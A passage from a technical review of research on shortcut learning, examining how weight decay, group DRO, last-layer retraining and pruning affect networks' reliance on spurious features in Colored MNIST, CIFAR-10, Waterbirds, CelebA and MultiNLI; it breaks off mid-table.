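The measure may nevertheless explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the noisy linear block, even though an ideal code based on the slabs would have been shorter. A network that guessed at chance on its first 4,000 slab examples would have a prequential code length of about 4,000 bits from those examples alone, as much as recording the labels that the linear rule left undetermined. If slabs are that slow to learn, the linear rule gave the shorter code by this measure. A learning curve for the slabs alone would settle the question.

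### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on their variant of Colored MNIST. The 32-by-32-pixel images came from two simulated environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. The mix of environments therefore controlled how well colour predicted the label.

In one version of the task, colour was a simple shortcut. Three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour predicted the label correctly 75 percent of the time, while the digit determined every label. A model that relies on colour needs about 0.81 bits per example to encode the labels. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when data are scarce and the digit when they are plentiful.

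The other version offered a complex shortcut. Colour alone was useless because the environments were balanced, and the digit predicted the label with at most 85 percent accuracy because some labels were randomly flipped. The watermarks, drawn from 50 patterns per environment, revealed which environment an image came from. A network that had memorized them could then predict the label from the colour, even when the label had been flipped. The theory predicts the network will rely on the digit at intermediate sizes and on the watermark at large ones.

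Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's description length by shuffling all the other features, training networks on what remained and applying prequential coding. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough outline of a digit takes fewer bits than a detailed one. They then trained new networks on the full task at different values of N and used a shuffling test like Shah and colleagues' to find which feature each network used. The observed switching point was the value of N at which a second feature began to matter more than the first.

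Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which the correlation alone doesn't show because it would be just as high if every prediction were too large by the same factor. Noisier colours made networks switch to the digit sooner, and a less reliable digit made them switch to the watermark sooner. Larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch to the watermark, as expected, since they take more bits to memorize.

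Some of this agreement is built into the method. Prequential coding assigns a long description length to features that a network needs many examples to learn, so the networks should need many examples before they use them. But the description lengths of isolated features didn't have to predict the outcome when the features competed.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in transformers trained on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, along with two other kinds of task. A transformer could predict the next ball by counting the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns, or by memorizing the training urns and working out which one the balls came from. At intermediate numbers of urns, the models first behaved as if they were counting and later as if they had memorized the urns. More urns delayed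 the change, just as more watermarks did. A formula that weighs loss against complexity, with three fitted parameters, closely matched the models' predictions. The experiment varied the length of training, with fresh sequences at every step, so the result supports the trade-off but not the exact equivalence between β and N.

### An untested multiplier

Marty and colleagues compared candidate models that each used a separate set of features, but real networks can combine them. Near the switching points, their networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change. The experiments used only small images and a fully connected network with two hidden layers. Photographs contain many partly predictive features that overlap, and the model with the shortest total description may use several at once. Extending the test to such images would take a lot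 of computation, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

They also varied the amount of data rather than an explicit penalty, keeping weight decay at 0.0001 throughout. Reducing a dataset lowers N in the formula, but it also leaves fewer exceptions, which a network can memorize more easily. A penalty does not remove any exceptions from the data.

The weight decay coefficient λ also does not multiply prequential description length, so doubling it may increase the penalties on the core feature and the shortcut by different factors. To test the prediction directly, an experimenter would have to hold N fixed, increase the penalty, and check whether networks return to the features they use with less data.

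## Experiments that vary weight decay with a planted shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a dataset and train the same network on it at several strengths of weight decay to see whether the network's reliance on the shortcut changes. Several groups have done this, but many of their results are hard to interpret because they are based on an accuracy that can fall for two reasons.

### What a sweep has to measure

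An experimenter might train a network on photographs of ten kinds of object, each with a border whose colour usually matches the class. After training, the experimenter removes the borders and measures accuracy, often called clean accuracy. If clean accuracy falls as the weight decay coefficient λ rises, the network may be relying more on the border. But it may also have learned less about everything, since the penalty shrinks all its weights.

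An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by testing on images that carry the border of a different class, provided they also count how many wrong answers follow each feature. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Network | Follows the object | Follows the border | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light decay | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Heavy decay, more reliance on the border | 40% | 50% | 10% |
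| Heavy decay, less learned overall | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Both heavily penalized networks lose 20 points of accuracy, but only one of them has shifted toward the border.

Another option is to show the border around a plain grey square. This tests whether the network can use the border, but not which cue it relies on when the border and object conflict. A network that normally relies on the object may still use the border when there is no object.

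As a control, the experimenter can repeat the sweep with random border colours. The difference in clean accuracy between the two sweeps at each λ is the part of the accuracy loss that the shortcut caused. The network must also use both features at the start, unlike the networks in Shah and colleagues' L2 and dropout test.

### Coloured borders on CIFAR-10

Truong and Truong (2026) report a sweep over seven values of λ in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, a preprint from Clevix, a small firm in Hanoi. They added a border four pixels wide to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour for each of the ten classes. The colour matched the class in 95 percent of the training images and was a random wrong one in the rest. They trained a convolutional network with about 288,000 weights on these images for 200 epochs (passes through the data).

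| λ | Sum of squared weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Grows to 5,000–14,000, then falls by less than 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The paper claims that intermediate weight decay shifts networks from relying on the shortcut to using real features. According to one caption, clean accuracy peaks in this intermediate range, at about 58 percent. The numbers in the text contradict this, since clean accuracy was as high or higher with light decay.

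The weakest setting, λ = 0.001, is close to no penalty. With the usual implementation of the optimizer they used, decay alone would shrink the squared weights by about 4 percent over the whole run, compared with about 98 percent at λ = 0.1.

The paper reports 13 CIFAR-10 runs for this network, which leaves only one run for each λ other than 0.1. The four runs at λ = 0.1 averaged 58.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Small differences between settings therefore mean little, but the fall to 26–44 percent is much too large to be chance.

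Truong and Truong also made a test set of borders on grey squares, which might have helped to explain the fall. They report shortcut reliance only at λ = 0.1, however, and the appendix gives no values for the other strengths. At λ = 0.1 they varied how often the colour matched the class:

| Colour matches class | Clean accuracy | Shortcut reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
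| 95% | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

Between 80 and 95 percent, clean accuracy fell by 16 points while the reliance score stayed at 0.7. Even a full set of these scores might therefore not have shown a change in how the network weighs the border against the object. As it stands, the sweep doesn't show whether heavy decay increases reliance on the border, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

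### Which solution has the smaller weights

The theory behind the preprint says that a network first fits the training data with a shortcut that needs large weights. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network reaches a solution based on real features, which needs smaller ones. Up to a constant factor, the number of steps this takes is

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{short}}}{V_{\text{core}}},$$

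where η is the step size and the two V's are the squared weights of the solutions. If the shortcut's are ten times as large, η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, the formula gives about 23,000 steps. Doubling λ should halve the delay, but the CIFAR-10 experiments did not show this relationship.

The direction of the predicted effect depends on which solution has the smaller weights, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In its formal definition, the shortcut has the larger weights. But its later explanation of why networks find the shortcut first depends on the shortcut having the smaller weights, as does a discussion of language models. In that case, weight decay would keep a network at the shortcut instead of moving it away.

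The paper says its experiments confirm the formal definition, with ratios of squared weights from 3 to 37. But the only ratio of 37 in its detailed results compares networks trained at λ = 0.001 and λ = 1.0 on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Stronger decay produces smaller weights whichever feature a network uses.

The proof also has a gap. In the proof, the network counts as having switched once the total size of its weights is small enough, but a network can shrink its weights and still keep the shortcut. For example, in one of the preprint's own results, a larger network with a form of rescaling called group normalization reached only 50.5 percent clean accuracy, even though its squared weights fell by 67 percent from their peak. The same network without normalization reached 69.8 percent.

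### Larger networks and two weak tests

The preprint's best evidence for its claim comes from ResNet18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights. Each setting had one run.

| λ | No normalization | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| 0.1 | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 1.0 | 49.5% | 74.7% |

Clean accuracy was highest at the middle strength of weight decay in both versions. Moderate decay can also improve accuracy on photographs that contain no shortcut, so measuring how much of the gain came from the model no longer using the border would require a control with random borders.

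Batch normalization also changes the penalty's effect. It divides each channel by its standard deviation across the batch, so halving the weights that feed a channel leaves its output nearly unchanged. This may be why accuracy stayed at 74.7 percent at λ = 1.0 even though the squared weights had fallen by 97 percent.

On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong found no effect from weight decay. Worst-group accuracy was between 7.2 and 9.3 percent at all six values of λ, with no clear trend. Their small networks already did far worse on the rare groups than the network in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, which scored 60.0 percent, so a penalty had little room to lower their accuracy further.

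On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling, with blond hair as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1 to 88.0 to 87.0 percent as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 to 1.0. Average accuracy fell less, from 90.9 to 90.2 percent, so the gap widened from 1.8 to 3.2 points. This is consistent with weight decay hurting the worst group most, but the change is too small to establish that with two runs per setting.

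### Patterns in a handful of training images

The clearest reduction in reliance on a planted shortcut comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of a single class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, each of which has at least 50,000 training images. Some of the seven patterns were small shapes, and others were random noise covering the whole image.

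The spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. Planting the strongest noise pattern in only three training images raised the score significantly. Patterns that changed the pixels more produced higher scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets.

Ordinary test accuracy barely reflected this. It stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 percent across all the MNIST networks, for example. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to test images from every other class. This spurious test accuracy began to drop more sharply once there were about 10 to 100 planted images.

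They then varied the strength of an L2 penalty, of random noise added to the inputs, and of gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step. At suitable strengths, the L2 penalty and the noise lowered the spurious score and raised spurious test accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy. Gradient clipping did not help without reducing clean accuracy, and none of the methods removed the effect completely. In the appendix, they repeated the test on all three datasets with a small pattern and a noise pattern, and found similar trends. The results appear only as charts, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state.

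The score alone would be weak evidence that the networks relied less on the pattern. A heavy penalty makes a network's probabilities less extreme, so fewer of them can rise by 0.1. Bombari and Mondelli's measure C eventually falls for a similar reason, because the outputs shrink. Spurious test accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so its rise is better evidence.

### Why a rare pattern is different

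Learning a pattern that occurs in ten images resembles memorizing those images. Yang and colleagues found a sign of this in a privacy test, in which a second model predicted whether an image had been in the training set. The second model was generally more successful on images with the pattern when there were few of them.

A penalty discourages such learning because the pattern can lower the average loss only slightly. If it lowers the loss by 1 on each of 10 images out of 60,000, the average falls by 0.00017. If the weights for the pattern add 1 to the sum of squares, any λ above 0.00017 adds a penalty larger than that reduction. A shortcut that lowers the loss by 0.1 on 95 percent of the images lowers the average by 0.095. If its weights also add 1 to the sum of squares, λ must be about 570 times as large before the penalty exceeds the reduction.

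The individual training steps show the same imbalance. A corner pixel is black in nearly every MNIST image, and a black pixel contributes no gradient to the weights attached to it. With batches of 100, one pass through the data takes 600 steps. Weight decay shrinks the corner weights at every step, but at most 10 of the steps include an image with a planted corner pattern.

The choice of optimizer may have made the penalty more effective. Yang and colleagues mostly used Adam, under which an L2 penalty shrinks weights with small past gradients the most. These are likely to include the weights used for a rare pattern.

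Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which a share γ of the positive examples carries the pattern and no negative example does. Their solution gives the ratio of the pattern's coefficient to the core feature's as

$$\frac{b}{a}=\frac{\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\sigma_c^2+\lambda)}{\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(1-\gamma)\lVert s\rVert^2+\sigma_s^2+\lambda},$$

where ‖s‖² is the squared size of the pattern, and σ_c² and σ_s² are the variances of the noise in the core and pattern inputs. If the core feature and the pattern are equally large, b/a is also the size of the pattern's effect on the output compared with the core feature's. The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations: 5 for the pattern's squared size, 0.5 for the core noise and 0.1 for the pattern noise.

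| λ | Pattern in 1% of positives | Pattern in 50% of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 24% |

The same penalty reduces relative reliance on the rare pattern and increases it on the common one. By this formula, the ratio falls with λ only when

$$\sigma_c^2>\sigma_s^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(1-\gamma)\lVert s\rVert^2.$$

A rare pattern is absent from nearly every example, so it varies little, and a penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance inputs most. In this example, a penalty increases relative reliance on the pattern when between 20 and 80 percent of the positive examples carry it. Above 80 percent, relative reliance again falls as λ increases, because the pattern is nearly constant within the positive class. Rarity matters because it lowers variance, so the result does not mean that a penalty increases reliance on every common shortcut.

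The experiments could have tested for such a reversal in neural networks. Yang and colleagues planted patterns in as many as 5,000 of the roughly 6,000 images in a class of digits or clothing. But their regularization results average over networks with only 1 to 100 planted images, so they don't cover patterns that appear in most of a class.

### Sparing the features known to be valid

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, report both the weight on the shortcut and test performance at each regularization strength, which makes their sweeps easier to interpret. They fitted a linear model to features extracted from the data. Their L2 penalty applied to the shortcut and other extracted features, but not to features they already knew to be valid.

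In a linear model trained on synthetic data, a fixed penalty that exempted the known features reduced reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut was correlated only with those features. The model could then get the same information from them without a penalty. When the shortcut was also correlated with valid features that the penalty covered, an L2 penalty spread weight across both and increased the model's reliance on the shortcut. The penalty also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label. In a small neural network, regularization was ineffective even when the shortcut was correlated only with the known features.

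These experiments conflict with the same paper's proof that an L2 penalty never increases the shortcut's weight. The argument shows only that the penalty shrinks the weights along certain directions that combine inputs. The weight on a single input can still grow, as it did in the earlier two-feature example.

The sweeps on other datasets gave mixed results:

- On a version of Colored MNIST whose colours matched the label in training and were reversed at test, raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the test AUC by nearly 0.9. The known features came from a separate model trained to predict the label, and the researchers had also built a set of images with random colours.
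- On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the shortcut was that contradictions contained negation words. Strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also harmed predictions.
- On hospital records, with ten planted variables that closely tracked how long patients stayed in intensive care, the methods had difficulty removing the shortcut.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) combined weight decay with methods that use masks on the training images to steer a network away from irrelevant features. On the DecoyDERM dataset, the accuracy of four methods varied with weight decay but not with the share of images that had masks. Another method, whose loss includes a strong guidance term, was largely insensitive to weight decay, so the effect of weight decay in such combinations depends on the other terms in the loss.

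### Weight decay in language models

Weight decay sweeps on language models have measured related effects, but not reliance on a planted shortcut. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) compares common and rare tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model predicts. As weight decay increased, the loss on rare tokens rose significantly, while performance on common ones hardly changed. The average training loss hid this increase because rare tokens contribute little to it.

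A penalty that suppresses a rare spurious pattern can also suppress rare but valid information, such as what the model should learn about rare tokens. The evidence against a common shortcut comes from its exceptions, which are also rare, so the penalty may lead a network to neglect that evidence.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests weight decay strengths from 0 to 1.0 in pretraining and measures how well the models adapt to later training on tasks such as reasoning and safety alignment. For one model with a billion weights, a strength of 0.6, six times the usual default, gave the lowest validation loss. Validation loss doesn't measure which features a model uses, and in Bombari and Mondelli's regression setting, choosing λ by this kind of loss favoured reliance on the shortcut. It is unknown whether the same happens in language models.

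## Experiments that vary weight decay on image benchmarks with known groups

Worst-group accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, covers images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but measuring it requires group labels, which Waterbirds and CelebA both have. Truong and Truong used CelebA to detect smiling, but the usual task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. Gender is the shortcut in that task, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The main experiments on these datasets date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks much smaller than current ones.

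### The same penalty under two objectives

In their 2019 paper on group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, once with ordinary training and once with group DRO. They compared the standard weight decay (λ = 0.0001) with a much stronger one.

| Dataset | λ | Objective | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
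|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | Ordinary | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | Group DRO | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | Ordinary | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | Group DRO | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | Ordinary | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
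| CelebA | 0.1 | Group DRO | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

On Waterbirds, strong weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy by 39 points under ordinary training but raised it by 8 points under group DRO. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 3 points under ordinary training and raised it by 46 points under group DRO.

The fall on Waterbirds left worst-group training accuracy at 35.7 percent, or 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The same network's average test accuracy of 95.7 percent implies that it recognized at least 84 percent of waterbirds on water. Its answer therefore depended heavily on the background, and the fall was not a general failure to learn.

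On CelebA, the strong penalty raised average accuracy under ordinary training by a percentage point but lowered worst-group accuracy. Someone tuning λ for average accuracy would therefore have chosen the strong penalty, much as Bombari and Mondelli predict for regression.

At the standard penalty, group DRO brought a gain of almost 17 points on Waterbirds, according to the paper's table. The claim in the paper's text that it brought no improvement at this penalty is therefore true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds. Both Waterbirds networks classified every training image correctly, so the two objectives must have led to different solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

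### Where the errors fall

Once a network fits every training example, its loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. Strong weight decay prevents a perfect fit, so the network misclassifies some training images, and the training objective determines which ones.

As a rough calculation, suppose that failing to fit the 56 waterbirds on land raises their average loss by 1. The average loss over all 4,795 training images then rises by only 0.012, so ordinary training favors leaving the group unfitted once fitting it adds more than 0.012 to the penalty. Under group DRO, the objective can rise by the full 1, so the penalty could be about 86 times as strong before leaving the group unfitted lowered the objective.

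The training errors under group DRO did fall elsewhere. For waterbirds on land, training accuracy was 15.4 points above the test accuracy of 84.6 percent, which means that the strongly penalized network still classified all 56 training images correctly. The remaining gap led Sagawa and colleagues to add a term to each group's loss,

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. This makes training concentrate on small groups, which tend to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA.

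Stopping training after one pass through the data had a similar effect to the strong penalty. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7 percent under ordinary training and 86.0 percent under group DRO. Early stopping also helped group DRO on the MultiNLI sentence pairs, where the model was BERT, a pretrained language model. Penalties from 0.01 to 10 did not improve on BERT's default of no penalty.

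Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on each image dataset and used worst-group validation accuracy to choose both the penalty and the stopping point. Even with this tuning, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 63.7 percent on Waterbirds and 47.8 percent on CelebA. Group DRO, for which they also tuned C, reached 91.4 and 88.9 percent.

The group labels do not have to be perfect. When the researchers replaced CelebA's gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9 percent.

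Differences in learning rate confound the comparison of penalties. Batch normalization interacts with the L2 penalty, so the researchers chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable at each penalty strength. With the strong penalty, the rate was a hundredth as large on Waterbirds and a tenth as large on CelebA. A lower rate may leave a network at an earlier stage of learning, and early stopping alone, like the strong penalty, was harmful under ordinary training and helpful under group DRO. Some of the fall from 60.0 to 21.3 percent may therefore come from slower training.

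### Larger networks and the cost of memorizing

Sagawa and colleagues varied model size in their 2020 study of overparameterization. They used reweighting, which scales each example's loss so that all groups count equally. On CelebA, they trained image networks of increasing width. On Waterbirds, they passed the outputs of a fixed, pretrained network through up to 10,000 random units and trained only the final weights.

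Larger models had higher average accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4 percent, while the networks large enough to fit all the training data fell below 40 percent. On Waterbirds, the highest worst-group accuracy was 73.4 percent, from a model with 90 random units, and models that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6 percent. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was low at every model size.

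They explain this through the weights that memorization requires. In their simplified linear model, each example has one core input, one shortcut input and a very large number of noise inputs whose squares sum to about σ². The noise inputs of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can use them to change its output on one example without affecting the others. Raising an example's margin by m this way adds about m²/σ² to the sum of the squared weights.

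A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions. A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize a fixed share of all the examples, because the core feature alone leaves them with too small a margin. With n examples and n_exc exceptions, the squared weights satisfy

$$\lVert w_{\text{short}}\rVert^2\le a+\frac{b\,n_{\text{exc}}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2},$$

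where a, b and c are positive constants. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut solution has the smaller weights. The resulting theorem covers an extreme case, with at most one exception in about 2,000 examples. There the maximum-margin solution gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model without noise inputs can get less than a quarter wrong under reweighting.

Simulations with exceptions in 10 percent of the examples showed the same pattern. Increasing model size no longer hurt performance on the worst group when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the shortcut with noise. In this account, the model relies on the shortcut because the core feature is noisier, not because it is more complex. Sagawa and colleagues leave the case of a core feature that is accurate but needs larger weights for future work.

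Unlike reweighting, discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size changes the maximum-margin solution, because using the core feature then requires less memorization. On CelebA, this left only 3.4 percent of the images, yet a large network trained on them reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9 percent.

The 2020 study also varied the penalty strength λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 in logistic regression on 10,000 random units, which avoids retraining a deep network with a new learning rate at each strength. Reweighted models did best on the worst group when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. Ordinary training did poorly at every strength, and models trained on balanced subsets did well at most of them. These results support the claim that a strong penalty helps when the objective protects small groups. They give less support to the steep fall under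 ordinary training, because ordinary training already did poorly here with almost no penalty.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the core feature even if its worst-group accuracy is low. An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which uses weighted sums of those numbers to choose a class. The extractor may represent the bird well while the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

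Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the last layer of an ordinarily trained network with a new one fitted on held-out images, using equal numbers from each group. The held-out Waterbirds data contain 133 images in each of the two smallest groups, so a balanced set has 532 images. They fitted the layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

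| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

These worst-group results are close to those of group DRO on the image datasets, without any change to the feature extractor. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background could still recognize birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent when the researchers put the birds on a plain grey background.

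The same test gave more mixed results on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks had ignored the complex feature. When the simple half predicted every label, worst-group accuracy was zero. Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover the complex feature from the network if it was a second digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or a truck. When the simple half did not match the label in 1 or 5 percent of the training images, they could recover the complex feature in all three cases.

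Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of networks that had been trained in different ways. Retraining improved the results of ordinary training from 68.9 to 91.1 percent on Waterbirds and from 44.0 to 89.4 percent on CelebA. The results of group DRO with early stopping changed little, from 90.7 to 89.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 90.6 to 91.1 percent on CelebA. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features, not from better features.

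However, Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns from the biased data. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2 percent when the researchers fitted a last layer to it, compared with 92.9 percent after they had also trained it on Waterbirds. Training on ImageNet had therefore already taught the network most of what it needed about birds. On MultiNLI, by contrast, training on the task raised BERT from 37.4 to 73.8 percent.

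Networks with better pretraining also did better after retraining. One large convolutional network with a weight decay of only 0.0001 reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2 percent on Waterbirds and 92.2 percent on CelebA after ordinary training followed by retraining.

### Damage in the earlier layers

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

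Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the loss of accuracy caused by shortcuts. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies in parallel. One copy learned from clean data. In the other, selected blocks learned from data with a shortcut, while the remaining blocks came from the clean copy. The difference between the two copies' error on clean images shows the effect of exposing the selected blocks to the shortcut.

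More than one block contributed to the damage. Early layers did so mainly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers mainly by losing information about the core feature. A new last layer cannot restore that information.

This result need not contradict the success of retraining on Waterbirds. In the more extreme of their two settings, Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with images in which the shortcut matched the label, leaving far fewer exceptions than in the standard dataset. They also found that the location of the damage varied considerably between datasets and architectures.

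### Weight decay and the features underneath

Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to separate any effect of weight decay on the features from any effect on how the last layer uses them. They trained ResNet-50 in the ordinary way at seven weight decay strengths from 0 to 0.01, without changing the learning rate.

Before last-layer retraining, some weight decay generally improved accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, the network trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best, but the highest afterwards. Weight decay had evidently made the original last layer rely less on gender without improving the representation of hair colour. Of the four image datasets, decay clearly improved the features only on satellite photographs, where the groups are regions of the world rather than combinations of class and shortcut.

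The improvement before retraining seems to conflict with the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found under ordinary training. One explanation is that the effect reverses as λ grows, with weight decay first limiting memorization and then suppressing the core feature. But the learning rates also differed. The product of learning rate and λ, which sets how fast the weights shrink, was initially three times as large in Izmailov and colleagues' strongest setting as in the strongly penalized Waterbirds runs. Confirming a reversal would take a single sweep over the whole range of λ with the same training schedule.

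Their sweep on MultiNLI covers a wider range and includes a measure of the shortcut, which is a negation word in the second sentence. They fitted one new last layer to predict the relation between the sentences and another to predict whether a negation word was present. All the figures below are worst-group accuracies.

| Weight decay | Original network | Relation, after retraining | Negation word |
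|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 53.0% |

As weight decay increased from 0 to 3, the shortcut became easier to recover from the network while the core feature became harder. If the network had simply been learning less, both would have become harder to recover, as they did at 10 and above. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that stronger weight decay can favour a shortcut inside a network, although the table does not show variation between runs.

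The cause may be a loss of pretraining rather than a preference for the simpler feature. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, not toward BERT's pretrained values. The experiment used the AdamW optimizer. Assuming its usual form and the paper's stated batch size and learning-rate schedule, a decay of 3 would by itself shrink the pretrained weights by about 60 percent over five passes through the data, and a decay of 10 by about 96 percent. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT from random weights with no decay, accuracy was 94.9 percent for the negation word and only 45.4 percent for the relation. Losing some of the pretraining could therefore produce the same shift toward the shortcut.

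## Pruning, distillation and penalties on things other than weights

Pruning deletes some of a network's weights, usually the smallest, whereas weight decay keeps them all. Distillation trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Engineers use both to fit networks onto phones and other devices with little memory. Other methods don't change the network's size but penalize its outputs or its sensitivity to particular features. Researchers designed several of these to reduce shortcut use.

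### Pruned language models

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) pruned BERT while fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, then tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 synthetic sentence pairs on which models that use common shortcuts do badly. Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Weights removed | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
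|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% |

Pruning BERT by 60 percent lowered its ordinary accuracy by less than a point, but its accuracy on HANS fell from 9.8 points above chance to 2.8. Removing 28 of its 144 attention heads, the units that combine information across words, had a similar effect. In three versions, ordinary accuracy stayed at 84.0 to 84.2 percent, while HANS accuracy fell to between 53.7 and 55.5 percent.

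The drops were smaller on two other tasks. At 60 percent pruning, ordinary accuracy on a fact-checking task was unchanged, and accuracy on two test sets that balance out the shortcuts fell by 1 to 2 points. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, ordinary accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and accuracy on two tests where the shortcuts fail fell by about 3 points.

Du and colleagues also divided the MultiNLI test examples into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between them was 16.1 points at 40 percent pruning and 22.7 points at 85 percent. Any damage to a network is likely to show first on hard examples, so this is weaker evidence than the HANS results, where ordinary accuracy hardly moved. But even the HANS results don't show that pruned networks are biased toward simple rules, since pruning, like heavy weight decay, also deletes part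 of what BERT learned in pretraining.

### A pruned face classifier

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks to detect blond hair in CelebA and removed between 30 and 99 percent of their weights during training, with 30 networks at each pruning level. Average accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent at 95 percent pruning, and to 91.0 percent at 99 percent.

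They concluded that pruning amplifies existing bias, because the new errors fell unevenly on different groups. For example, the network's rate of mistaking non-blond men for blond rose by 50 percent, compared with 6 percent for women. But these increases are relative to the starting rates, some of which were very low. The table shows the corresponding error rates and the change that would follow if the network simply relied more on gender.

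| Error | No pruning | 95% pruning | Expected with more reliance on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
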